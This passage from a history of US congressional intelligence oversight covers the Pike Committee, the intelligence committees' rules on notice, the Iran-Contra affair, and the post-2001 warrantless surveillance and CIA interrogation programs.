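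Congress created the permanent committees and, later, the surveillance court, but it never passed the charters. Presidents filled part of that gap with executive orders, which their successors could replace. President Carter's 1978 order, for example, lasted only until 1981.

### The Pike Committee

The House first put Nedzi in charge of its inquiry, but Democrats on his committee rebelled in June 1975 when they learned that he had known about the Family Jewels. In July the House replaced the committee with a new one under Pike.

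Pike cared less about scandal than about how well the agencies performed and how much they cost. His committee studied their failure to foresee events such as the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. It concluded that the country was spending several times more on intelligence than Congress had been told. A routine overseer should ask similar questions every year.

The Pike Committee also disagreed with Church about who controlled the CIA. Church had publicly suggested that the agency might have behaved like a "rogue elephant", but the Pike Committee found it "utterly responsive" to the President and the national security adviser. The CHAOS files fit Pike's view better, since the White House kept pressing the agency for more. If Pike was right, a committee that supervises only the agencies will not oversee the people who give them orders.

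Pike would not accept the executive's conditions on secret material. In September 1975 his committee published a passage about Egyptian military communications that included four words the administration considered secret. Ford cut off the committee's access to classified documents. To regain access, the committee agreed that the President would make the final decision on what it could release. In November it voted to cite Secretary of State Henry Kissinger for contempt over subpoenaed documents, then dropped the matter after a compromise.

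The two sides then disagreed about whether the agreement on secrets covered the committee's final report. On January 29, 1976, the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the report unless the President approved its release. Schorr gave his copy to the Village Voice, a New York newspaper, which printed most of it in February. The House spent months investigating the leak but never found Schorr's source. A commercial publisher later issued the full text as *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (House Select Committee on Intelligence, 1976).

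Tactics partly explain why Church and Pike had different outcomes. Church let the agencies argue for deletions and kept the support of most Republicans, so he could publish over Ford's objection. Pike treated the executive's control of classification as illegitimate, and the House eventually sided with the executive. The drawback of Church's method was that it gave the agencies some influence over what the public read.

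### Did the inquiry damage the agencies?

Critics said that the investigations were exposing secrets and frightening off foreign partners, and that Church was using them to run for president. He declared his candidacy in March 1976. The most serious accusation came after Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, was murdered in December 1975. Officials and commentators linked his death to the climate the inquiries had created, and public sympathy moved toward the CIA.

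The evidence does not support blaming the committee for Welch's death, since the committee had not published his name. The American magazine CounterSpy had identified him as a CIA officer earlier that year, and an Athens newspaper had printed his name and address in November.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, former Secretary of State James Baker and others argued more broadly that the hearings had left American intelligence weaker and more cautious. The reforms were meant to produce some caution, and the committee's defenders reply that an agency acting within known legal limits can count on more public support. They can also point out that the agencies were themselves responsible for much of the wasted effort, since years of CHAOS produced no sign of foreign control. The claim of lasting damage is plausible but largely unproven, because it is hard to count the operations that officers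 decided not to propose or the informants who stayed away.

Other critics think the reforms did too little. In *Burglaries, Assassinations, and Mind Control*, Barry (2026) interviewed Matthew Guariglia and Brian Hochman, scholars who edited a fiftieth-anniversary edition of the committee's report. Guariglia first read the report after the 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance and was struck by how current it seemed. The interview includes the charge that the government still spies on people for their political beliefs, regardless of the law, and can now collect data on them far more easily.

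### The committee's own secrets

The committee left a large archive that the public has never fully seen. Under a 1980 Senate resolution, those records became eligible for release in October 2026, once officials had reviewed them for information that should stay secret. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) directed the CIA to prioritize the review and supported the agency's use of AI tools to speed it up.

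No release under that process was publicly known by early December 2026. Several dozen Church Committee records came out in 2025, but as part of the separate release of files on the Kennedy assassination, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of JFK Releases 2026* (2026). The CIA therefore has a large say in when the public can read the rest of the Senate's investigation into it.

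## 1976–1991: Permanent committees, rules on notice and the Iran-Contra affair

On May 19, 1976, the Senate voted 72 to 22 to create a permanent intelligence committee, as the Church Committee had urged. The vote followed ten days of debate and five versions of the founding text, according to a Congressional Research Service legislative history. The House created its own committee in July 1977. Congress then passed laws on what the executive had to tell the two committees, and when. Reagan administration officials evaded those laws in the Iran-Contra affair, and Congress rewrote them in 1991.

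### How the committees work

Senate Resolution 400 gave the Senate committee fifteen members. Eight came from the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees, with one member of each party from each. The other seven came from the Senate at large, four from the majority party and three from the minority. The majority therefore led by a single vote, however many seats it held in the Senate. A vice chairman from the minority party took over when the chairman was away. The House followed its usual party ratios and gave Democrats nine of the thirteen seats on its first committee.

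The version of the resolution in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress* limited senators to eight consecutive years on the intelligence committee. The limit guarded against members growing too close to the agencies, as had happened on the atomic energy committee, where most members stayed for years. It also removed senators soon after they had learned the subject. The Senate dropped the limit in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission called for more expertise.

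The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence can issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and hire its own staff. Its first rules, *Rules of Procedure for the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1976), let five members ask the chairman or vice chairman to authorize an investigation, and let every member see every paper the committee received. Both rules remain in the version the committee published in the Congressional Record (2025). The right to see every paper does not help members when the executive gives a paper only to the committee's leaders.

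Committee staff need a security clearance and must swear to follow the Senate's secrecy rules. The committee decides who gets a clearance after consulting the head of the intelligence agencies, so the CIA cannot choose on its own who examines it. Other legislators have much less help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a House member may have only two personal aides with clearances, and those aides may not see compartmented information. Senators may normally have two, or three if they sit on certain panels, such as the Armed Services or Foreign Relations committees.

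The resolution also barred the Senate from appropriating money for intelligence unless it had first passed a bill authorizing the spending. Such bills are normally public, but according to a CIA summary of the resolution, senators agreed during the debate that this requirement would not force them to disclose the budget. They put the numbers in a classified annex. The public bill contains general provisions and refers to a secret schedule of amounts, and the annex explains those amounts and gives the agencies instructions. Members outside the committee can read the annex in a secure room, but they don't have to do so before voting.

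In May 1977, when even the total intelligence budget was secret, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence voted 9 to 8 to recommend publishing a single overall figure, according to its report *Whether Disclosure of Funds for the Intelligence Activities of the United States* (1977). Congress did not require the executive to publish the total every year until 2007.

The resolution was weakest on access to information. It stated only "the sense of the Senate" that agencies should keep the committee "fully and currently informed", because one chamber cannot impose a legal duty on the executive by itself. The atomic energy committee, by contrast, had held a statutory right to information since 1946.

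### Publishing a secret over the President's objection

Section 8 of the resolution gave the committee a way to publish information that the President wanted to keep secret. The U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* contains the current procedure:

1. Any member can request a vote on publishing something, and the committee must meet to vote within five days.
2. If a majority favors publication and the executive still wants secrecy, the committee consults the Senate's two party leaders and then notifies the President.
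3. The President has five days to object, personally and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
4. If the President objects, the committee or the two leaders acting together can refer the dispute to the full Senate.
5. The Senate debates in closed session and votes in open session. It can approve publication, forbid it or leave the final decision to the committee.

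The full Senate had apparently never voted under this procedure by 2014, according to *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), an article on the congressional law blog Point of Order. Senators Ron Wyden and Tom Coburn, who both sat on the committee, said in a McClatchy story carried by the Anchorage Daily News (2013) that they had not known the provision existed. Wyden had spent two years trying to start a public debate about the National Security Agency's collection of telephone records.

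In 2014 the committee wanted to publish its findings on the CIA's interrogation program. It voted 11 to 3 to send them to President Obama for declassification and did not invoke Section 8, according to Point of Order's *SSCI's Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate's Prerogatives* (2014). The law professor Marty Lederman defended this choice, arguing that the procedure was for rare cases in which the committee and the President could not agree. Others see it as a bargaining tool that can work without a vote. But the threat is only useful if officials believe the committee might carry it out, and after almost forty years they had little reason to.

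A senator who disclosed the same information on their own could face censure or expulsion. The Speech or Debate Clause does not protect members from discipline by their own chamber.

The House has a similar rule, which the Pike Committee drafted. According to the Federation of American Scientists, nobody had successfully used it before January 2018. That month the House committee's Republican majority voted to release a classified memo criticizing the FBI's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, and President Trump allowed its publication. Unredacted's *From Otis Pike to Devin Nunes* (2018) notes that Pike wanted the rule to stop the executive from obstructing Congress, and that Nunes, the committee's chairman, used it to obstruct an executive agency.

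### Who must be told, and when

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required the President to report covert actions to Congress "in a timely fashion", which could mean after they had begun. Once the two intelligence committees existed, eight committees had a right to these reports. Officials complained that this was too many people to keep a secret.

The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the number of committees that received notice of covert actions from eight to two, the House and Senate intelligence committees. In exchange, it wrote into law the duty to keep those two "fully and currently informed" of all intelligence activities, including significant plans. It also created the Gang of Eight and let the President limit advance notice to them in extraordinary circumstances. A President who gave no advance notice had to explain the delay and inform the committees "in a timely fashion,"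 which Congress did not define as a number of days.

Congress replaced these provisions in 1991, and the replacements, with later amendments, are still the law. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* make the President responsible for keeping the committees informed and for promptly reporting illegal intelligence activities. Officials cannot withhold information from the committees on the ground that sharing it would be an unauthorized disclosure. However, agencies' reporting duties are subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters", and an agency that wants to withhold something can try to rely on that language.

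The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* normally requires the President to report a finding in writing to both committees before the operation starts. If the President tells only the Gang of Eight, he must give written reasons, and the other committee members must still receive notice of the finding and a general description of it. Within 180 days, the President must either give every committee member access or explain in writing to the Gang of Eight why the restriction should continue. Congress added the 180-day rule in 2010, after years of dispute over surveillance and interrogation programs known to only a few members. The rule requires the President to reconsider the restriction but allows him to renew it.

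Officials sometimes brief only the "Four Corners", the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, on sensitive intelligence activities other than covert action. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a custom with no basis in statute.

Separate laws cover programs with restricted access lists. Since 2022, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* has required the Director of National Intelligence to brief Congress at least twice a year on every controlled access program. An agency must notify Congress before it creates a program or a new compartment inside one. It cannot spend money on a program or compartment created since December 23, 2024, until it has given that notice. Agencies must also list all active compartments each year, which lets Congress notice that a program has split or disappeared. Since 2024, they have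 generally had to give notice before moving a capability out of a controlled access program, for example into a special access program at the Defense Department, where different committees would supervise it.

A 1987 provision of the U.S. Code governs the Defense Department's special access programs. The department must tell the armed services and appropriations committees about a new program and wait 30 days before starting it. The law also required annual reports describing the programs and their costs, although a note in the Code lists that requirement as having ended in December 2021. The Secretary of Defense can leave particular information out of these reports if including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and of the appropriations subcommittees on defense. None of these twelve seats is on the intelligence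 committees. The exception does not cover the 30-day notice that a program exists.

The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, enacted in 2022, covers secret programs in parts of the government that the other notice rules do not reach. It applies even to a program set up at the President's direction.

| Activity | Who must be told | When |
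|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activities in general | Both intelligence committees | Continuously, including significant plans |
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Before it starts |
| Covert action in extraordinary circumstances | Gang of Eight | Before it starts |
| Covert action begun without notice | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion", with reasons |
| Controlled access program | Intelligence and appropriations committees; four party leaders | Before creation, then at least twice a year |
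| Special access program | Armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days before it starts |
| Waived details of a special access program | Chairs and senior minority members of those committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees | When the Secretary omits them from a report |
| Secret program covered by no other notice rule | Four party leaders | 30 days before it starts, with a briefing before any spending |

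None of these rules gives Congress a veto. The law states that the President does not need the committees' approval to begin an intelligence activity. Congress can refuse to fund an activity, which bars the agencies from spending other money on it. But cutting funds requires votes in both chambers, and a leader who has received a restricted briefing cannot tell most colleagues why they should vote for the cut.

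### Congress cuts off money for the Contras

In December 1981 President Reagan approved covert support for the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government of Nicaragua. The administration told the intelligence committees that it wanted to stop weapons from reaching guerrillas in El Salvador, but members came to suspect that it wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas. In 1982 Congress passed the first of several restrictions named after Edward Boland, chairman of the House intelligence committee. It barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing the Nicaraguan government.

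The CIA kept supporting the Contras and argued that its support had other purposes. In April 1984 the Wall Street Journal reported that the agency itself had helped mine Nicaragua's harbors. William Casey, the CIA director, had mentioned the mines to the Senate committee in one sentence of a long briefing, and its Republican chairman, Barry Goldwater, had missed it. Goldwater wrote Casey a furious letter, and Casey then signed an agreement to notify the committee of significant changes to existing operations, a requirement that Congress later put into law.

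In October 1984 Congress went further with a new Boland amendment, which prohibited the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support military operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly. On paper, this was delegated oversight at its strongest, because the committees had learned of an operation, disagreed with it and persuaded Congress to stop funding it.

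### The White House runs its own operation

The work moved to the staff of the National Security Council, the body that advises the President on foreign and military policy. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, helped the Contras get weapons and military advice. He worked with Richard Secord, a retired general whose network of companies bought arms and ran supply flights. Money came from private donors and foreign governments, including about $32 million from Saudi Arabia. Congress therefore could not stop the operation by refusing to fund it.

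Meanwhile, the administration was secretly selling weapons to Iran, which it publicly urged other countries not to arm. It hoped Iran would help free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. Israel made the first shipments in August and September 1985, with American approval. In November the CIA helped deliver another shipment before Reagan had signed a finding. The agency's deputy director objected when he found out, and on December 5 Reagan signed a finding that retroactively approved the CIA's help. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, later tore it up.

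On January 17, 1986, Reagan signed a new finding for direct American arms sales to Iran and ordered CIA Director Casey not to tell Congress until directed. The 1980 law allowed the President to limit advance notice to eight members of Congress, but Reagan did not tell even them. The administration relied instead on the requirement to report "in a timely fashion", and had still not reported ten months later.

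Iran paid much more for the weapons than they had cost the U.S. government. North and Secord used at least $3.8 million of the difference to support the Contras.

### The committees ask and accept the answer

Newspapers began reporting on North's work with the Contras in the summer of 1985. Representative Lee Hamilton, who had succeeded Boland as chairman of the House intelligence committee, asked the White House whether the reports were true. Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser, replied in writing that the staff had complied with the letter and spirit of the law. He also denied any violation when the Senate committee's leaders asked.

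In the summer of 1986, a House member introduced a resolution demanding documents. Members of Hamilton's committee met North in the White House on August 6, and he denied giving the Contras military advice or raising money for them. The committee accepted his denial and dropped the resolution. Poindexter congratulated North in a message. North admitted at the 1987 hearings that he had misled the members.

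The committee had a specific allegation and was speaking to the person responsible, but it met him informally, did not put him under oath and did not subpoena his files. It had the formal powers to do more. Its members assumed that a White House official would not lie to them directly, and many did not want to confront a popular President.

### A downed aircraft and a Lebanese magazine

On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons to the Contras. One American crew member, Eugene Hasenfus, survived and told reporters that he believed he was working for the CIA. Elliott Abrams, the State Department official responsible for Latin America, and Clair George, the head of CIA operations, gave congressional committees misleading accounts of the flight. Abrams later pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress, and a jury convicted George of making false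 statements.

On November 3 Ash-Shiraa, a Lebanese magazine, revealed that McFarlane had secretly visited Tehran and that the United States had been selling arms to Iran. Justice Department lawyers then searched North's office and found a memo about sending the profits to the Contras. Attorney General Edwin Meese announced the discovery on November 25. By then North had shredded many other documents.

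The secret Contra operation had lasted for about two years and the arms sales for fifteen months. The press had published the first accounts of North's role, enemy soldiers had shot down the plane, and a foreign magazine had exposed the Iran initiative. The intelligence committees uncovered neither operation, and no one inside the government reported them to Congress, although officials at several agencies knew about parts of them.

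### The joint inquiry

In January 1987 the Senate and the House each created a special committee to investigate, and the two committees held joint hearings. They interviewed more than 500 people and examined over 300,000 documents. Reagan did not claim executive privilege and let them see relevant extracts from his diary. As in 1975, Congress got very good access once the scandal was public.

The committees still could not determine whether Reagan had known about the transfer of profits to the Contras. Poindexter testified that he had approved the transfer and deliberately not told Reagan, to protect him. The committees had no surviving document that contradicted this, and Casey had died in May. They criticized Reagan for failing to know what his advisers were doing.

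The inquiry also damaged the criminal cases. The committees got testimony from North and Poindexter by promising that prosecutors would not use it against them. Juries convicted both men, but appeals courts overturned the convictions because the televised testimony might have influenced witnesses. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people involved, including McFarlane, Abrams and George. The public learned a great deal from the inquiry, but the officials who had deceived Congress faced few lasting penalties.

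The committees published a joint report in November 1987. All fifteen Democrats and three Republican senators supported the majority's conclusions, and the other eight Republicans signed a minority report. Its best-known author was Representative Dick Cheney, the senior Republican on the House committee.

### Two views of presidential power

The majority blamed "secrecy, deception, and disdain for the law". It did not think the notice laws were the main problem, since officials had disobeyed them. It considered the private and foreign money especially dangerous, because Congress's control of spending does not restrain a President who can pay for a foreign policy with gifts from other governments.

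The minority accepted that officials had made serious mistakes, but thought the majority had misread the Constitution. It argued that the President has his own authority to conduct diplomacy, gather intelligence and protect Americans abroad, and that Congress cannot take this away by passing a law. In its view, Congress may refuse to fund an army or a CIA program, but may not use its spending power to stop the President or his personal staff from talking to foreign governments, even if they are encouraging those governments to help the Contras. The minority therefore concluded that much of what North did was legal, and that any Boland amendment that forbade it would have been unconstitutional. A lawyer for the President's Intelligence Oversight Board had also advised in 1985 that the amendment did not cover the National Security Council staff, although he had spoken to North only briefly.

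This position has historical support. The first Congress gave President Washington money for diplomacy and let him keep some details secret. In 1846 President Polk refused to show the House records of confidential spending. The minority also relied on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation*, a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court described the President as the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations. The argument also had a practical basis, since an official who disagrees with a secret operation can stop it by leaking, and each additional person told may therefore gain a kind of veto. The minority wanted to merge the two intelligence committees into one smaller joint committee and reduce the Gang of Eight to four members.

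The minority's best example came from a Democratic administration. In 1979 and 1980, six American diplomats hid with Canadian officials in Tehran while the CIA planned their escape. Canada did not want Congress to know in advance, and President Carter withheld notice until the Americans were safe. The United States might have lost Canada's help if a rule had required advance notice in every case.

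That case supports a short delay when lives and an ally's cooperation depend on it, but it does little to justify ten months of silence about a continuing series of arms sales. The *Curtiss-Wright* decision is also weaker support than it first appears. Congress had authorized the President's action, so the Court was not deciding whether he could act against a statute. Congress plainly has some authority here, because the Constitution gives it power over spending, foreign commerce and the rules for the armed forces.

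North testified at the 1987 hearings that members of Congress had leaked details of the interception of a plane carrying the hijackers of the cruise ship Achille Lauro. Newsweek then reported that North himself had been one of its sources. Leaks from Congress do happen, but the executive has many more people with access to secrets and its own reasons to leak.

Above all, the constitutional argument cannot excuse the false statements. A President who thinks a spending ban is unconstitutional can veto it or openly refuse to obey it, and Congress and the voters can respond. Reagan signed the Boland restrictions, and his aides told the committees they were complying. Even the minority criticized officials for misleading Congress.

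The dispute over notice remains unresolved. In December 1986 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the requirement of "timely" notice left the President almost complete discretion over when to notify Congress. No court has ruled on the question. President George W. Bush repeatedly objected to provisions requiring 30 days' notice of new special access programs, and President Trump objected in almost the same words in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022). Both claimed that the President's authority to control national security information comes from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress. Cheney, by then vice president, told reporters in 2005 to read the minority report if they wanted to understand his view of presidential power.

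### An inspector general for the CIA

The joint inquiry found that the CIA's inspector general had lacked the staff and persistence to investigate the affair properly. The director appointed the inspector general and could remove him, so the inspector general was unlikely to investigate the director's own conduct seriously. In 1989 Congress created an independent inspector general for the CIA, over the agency's objections. The President appoints this official with the Senate's consent and must explain any removal to the intelligence committees.

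The law also gave the inspector general a route to Congress. He writes a report every six months, which the director must forward to the committees. The director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the committees within seven days. The inspector general's 1963 objections to the drug experiments had stayed inside the CIA, but after 1989 similar objections would normally reach people outside it.

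### The 1991 reforms

Congress designed many of the 1991 rules on covert action to prevent a repeat of Iran-Contra. A finding must now be in writing or, in an emergency, be put in writing within 48 hours. It cannot approve something that has already happened or authorize a violation of any statute. The President must give the chairman of each intelligence committee a signed copy, so an adviser can no longer destroy the only record. The rules cover every "department, agency, or entity" of the government, which leaves less room to claim that White House staff are exempt. The finding must name each government body with a significant role and state whether outsiders, such as a foreign government or a private company, will fund or carry out the operation.

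These rules made it harder to hide an operation while claiming to obey the law. They did less to stop officials who were willing to lie, because the committees still had no independent way to learn of unreported operations.

Congress also tried to set a firm deadline for notice. In March 1988 the Senate voted 71 to 19 to require notice of every covert action within 48 hours. House leaders dropped the proposal in 1989 as a gesture of goodwill to the new President, George H. W. Bush. Bush promised to give notice within a few days in most cases, but said he might rely on his constitutional authority to wait longer.

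Congress passed a version of the other reforms in 1990. Bush refused to sign it, partly because it would have treated some U.S. requests that foreign governments or private citizens help as covert actions. Congress removed that provision, and Bush signed the revised bill on August 14, 1991. Legislators recorded their understanding that "in a timely fashion" meant within a few days. Bush rejected any interpretation that would limit his constitutional powers, and the law still uses the phrase without defining it.

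## 2001–2014: Surveillance and interrogation programs known to a few members

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush approved two secret programs. The National Security Agency collected Americans' international communications without court orders, and the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and interrogated them brutally. Unlike Reagan, who had told nobody in Congress about his arms sales to Iran, Bush's officials told a few members about both programs, but for about four years they told only those few.

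### A surveillance program outside the court

Soon after the attacks, the CIA director, George Tenet, asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether the NSA could do more against terrorism. Hayden replied that it could not under its existing authority, and described what would be useful and technically possible with more authority. On October 4, 2001, Bush signed an authorization based on Hayden's ideas. The program, code-named Stellar Wind, let the NSA intercept calls and emails entering or leaving the United States when it had reason to think one party was linked to al-Qaeda. The NSA also collected bulk records of who had contacted whom. A 1978 law normally required a court order for wiretaps of this kind.

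The NSA needed help from private companies. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report*, a draft that later leaked, three companies gave the agency access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the United States. Deeks counts companies among the outsiders who can object to a secret program, and two companies hesitated. One asked for a letter from the Attorney General certifying that the program was legal, and the general counsel of another eventually decided not to take part, but the public heard nothing of this at the time.

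Bush renewed the program about every 45 days, and each renewal came with an assessment of the terrorist threat. The CIA drafted these assessments until May 2003, when the new Terrorist Threat Integration Center took over. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by five agencies' inspectors general, describes how officials prepared them. At first, the analysts did not know what the assessments were for. Tenet's chief of staff then added a paragraph recommending the surveillance. He recalled that a senior White House official first gave him the paragraph. If a draft did not make a compelling case for renewal, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more material.

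Legal review was just as narrow. For the first year and a half, a single lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, assessed whether the program was lawful, and his supervisor did not know he was doing it. When the NSA's lawyers and inspector general asked to read Yoo's opinion, the Vice President's counsel, David Addington, refused. The inspector general had not learned of the program until August 2002, ten months after it began. According to the NSA's general counsel at the time, the President would not allow it sooner. That detail comes from the *StellarWind IG Report*, the classified version of the 2009 review, which the government partly released after a New York Times lawsuit.

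### Briefings without notes or staff

Hayden and White House officials first briefed members of Congress on October 25, 2001, three weeks after the program started. They spoke to the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees: Porter Goss, Nancy Pelosi, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby.

On October 1, Hayden told the House committee that the NSA was reading its existing powers broadly. Nancy Pelosi wrote to him on October 11 to ask whether the President had specifically authorized what the NSA was doing. Bush had signed his order a week earlier. *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Pelosi's office, reproduces parts of Hayden's October 18 reply. In those parts, he mentioned only his own authorities.

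Officials held 17 briefings for members and their staff before the press exposed the program in December 2005. Hayden needed White House approval for each member he told. Those who attended the restricted briefings could not take notes, consult their own lawyers or discuss what they had heard with other committee members, as Representative Jane Harman later complained.

No statute imposed those limits. The Federation of American Scientists highlighted a finding by congressional researchers that the ban on telling colleagues and cleared staff was a convention. When Congress created the Gang of Eight in 1980, the law's sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when to inform the full committees, and each committee to write procedures for this. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* found no such procedures in the committees' rules. Members who had attended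 these briefings said that any procedures in use had come from the executive branch.

The administration may also have broken the notice law. Cumming (2006) pointed out in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed* that the law let the President limit notice to the Gang of Eight only for covert action. Stellar Wind collected intelligence and was not meant to influence events abroad, so both full committees apparently had a right to know about it. The administration's best defense was the clause protecting sensitive sources and methods. Senator Arlen Specter, who had chaired the Senate committee in the mid-1990s, also thought the limited notice violated the law, though he added that the Gang of Eight had not learned very much when he was chairman.

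On July 17, 2003, John D. Rockefeller IV, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing and then wrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, because he could not show it to a typist. He wrote that the program raised "profound oversight issues" and that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". According to Shrader's Associated Press report, *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*, he felt unable to "fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard without staff or lawyers to consult. Rockefeller kept a copy of the letter. The reporter James Risen, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

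### The Justice Department objects

Yoo left the Justice Department in May 2003. His successors on the program, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found serious mistakes in his opinions. Yoo had argued that Congress did not intend the 1978 surveillance law to cover wartime operations, but he had not mentioned that the law allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war. He had also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinions could not show that those activities were legal.

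In March 2004 James Comey, who was acting as Attorney General while John Ashcroft was in intensive care, refused to approve renewing the program unless the White House changed it. On March 10 Cheney and other officials called the Gang of Eight to the White House to discuss the dispute but invited nobody from the Justice Department. That evening Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, and Andrew Card, the chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft told them that he shared the legal concerns and that Comey was in charge.

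Bush renewed the program the next day with Gonzales's signature in place of the Attorney General's. Comey and Goldsmith drafted letters of resignation, and so did Robert Mueller, the FBI director. After meeting Comey and Mueller on March 12, Bush gave way. On March 17 he decided to modify some of the disputed activities and stop others. (The FISA court later approved parts of the program.)

No briefing of Congress before the exposure is known to have had a comparable effect. The congressional leaders had only heard presentations, while the Justice Department lawyers could read the legal opinions, compare them with what the NSA was doing and spend months on the problem. The lawyers could also threaten to resign together, which would have exposed the dispute.

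### Did the briefed members consent?

The White House said members had received more than a dozen briefings and had the chance to approve or disapprove. Hayden told the inspectors general that no member had ever suggested stopping the program. In a television interview quoted by Media Matters (2006), he said he "never left the room believing we had to do anything differently". Gonzales said the leaders at the March 2004 meeting broadly agreed that the program should continue.

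Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader in 2004, all denied any such agreement. Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear. The inspectors general did not interview the congressional leaders, so their report does not resolve the conflict.

Both sides may be describing the same meetings accurately. The law did not require members to approve the program, and if no member demanded that it stop, officials could take that as support. Rockefeller's letter to Cheney is good evidence that he had doubts in 2003, but he did not ask Cheney in it to end the program.

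Pat Roberts, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, criticized Rockefeller, saying that a senator had significant tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools", according to The Washington Times (2005). Roberts was partly right. Rockefeller could have pressed for the whole committee to hear about the program, or asked for a vote on disclosure under the Senate's own procedure. But he could not have cut off the program's funding without votes from senators who did not know it existed.

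### Exposure and the 2009 review

The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping on December 16, 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. The program had been running for four years and two months. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had been one of the newspaper's sources.

Even then, the full intelligence committees waited five more months for their first briefing, which came in May 2006, just before Hayden's confirmation hearing as CIA director. Sen. Pat Roberts had insisted on it so that members could question Hayden properly, according to his office's release, *Senator Roberts Convinces White House to Allow Full Intelligence Committee to be Briefed*. The Senate's power to reject a nominee helped the committees, as it had helped the atomic energy committee in 1958. Until the May briefing, only 31 members of Congress had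 received one, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given*.

The last presidential authorization expired in February 2007. In 2008 Congress passed a law that gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the program he acknowledged. The law also ordered the inspectors general to investigate the program.

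The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people, but Yoo, Addington, Ashcroft, Card and Tenet did not take part. The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer for the first legal review. The NSA's inspector general found no intentional misuse of the program.

The program's value was harder to establish. Most intelligence officials struggled to name specific successes, though Hayden thought it would have identified two of the September 11 hijackers if it had existed earlier. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Secrecy was part of the reason, because FBI agents received leads with too little detail to judge them and the CIA had cleared too few of the working analysts who could have used the information. At the NSA, most of the staff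 running the program were not allowed to read the President's authorization, and an internal investigation found that this was a main cause of two early violations of it.

### The CIA's secret prisons

On September 17, 2001, Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain terrorism suspects. In August 2002 the agency began using what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on a prisoner known as Abu Zubaydah. Among other things, interrogators slammed him against a wall, deprived him of sleep and waterboarded him, pouring water over a cloth on his face so that he felt he was drowning. Yoo had helped write the legal opinion that approved the techniques.

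The CIA briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees on the techniques in September 2002, after it had already used them. What it told them is still in dispute. Pelosi said in 2009 that officials had mentioned waterboarding only to say they were not using it. Goss, who attended the same briefing, said that members had understood what the CIA was doing. Graham did not remember hearing about waterboarding. The CIA had listed four dates on which it said it had briefed him, but after he checked his notebooks, the agency conceded that three were wrong.

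The agency's own records do not settle the matter. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the draft record of the House briefing said that the leaders had questioned whether the techniques were legal, but a CIA lawyer deleted that sentence. When Graham asked for more information, officials planned in internal emails to avoid answering until he left the committee in January 2003. As in the 1950s, the agency had written the main record of what it told its supervisors.

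Harman, who replaced Pelosi on the House committee, objected in writing in February 2003. She asked the CIA whether the President had approved the techniques and urged it not to carry out its plan to destroy videotapes of interrogations, because the tapes would be the best proof that the written record was accurate.

Congress made the CIA's inspector general independent in 1989 so that internal warnings would reach people outside the agency. In May 2004, the inspector general completed a critical review, which described interrogators using methods that nobody had authorized. The agency showed the review to the leaders of the intelligence committees, but the Senate committee's other members could not read it until 2006.

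Officials disagreed on whether the law allowed such limited notice. Dennis Blair, President Obama's first director of national intelligence, said the program was not a covert action and notice of it should not have been limited to the Gang of Eight (Federation of American Scientists, 2009). Hayden, who led the CIA from 2006 to 2009, said it had begun as a covert action.

In December 2002, the Washington Post described harsh CIA interrogations, which had begun four months earlier. In November 2005, it described the agency's network of secret prisons. Bush publicly acknowledged the program on September 6, 2006, and the CIA briefed the full Senate committee the same day. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody.

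### From destroyed tapes to a 6,700-page study

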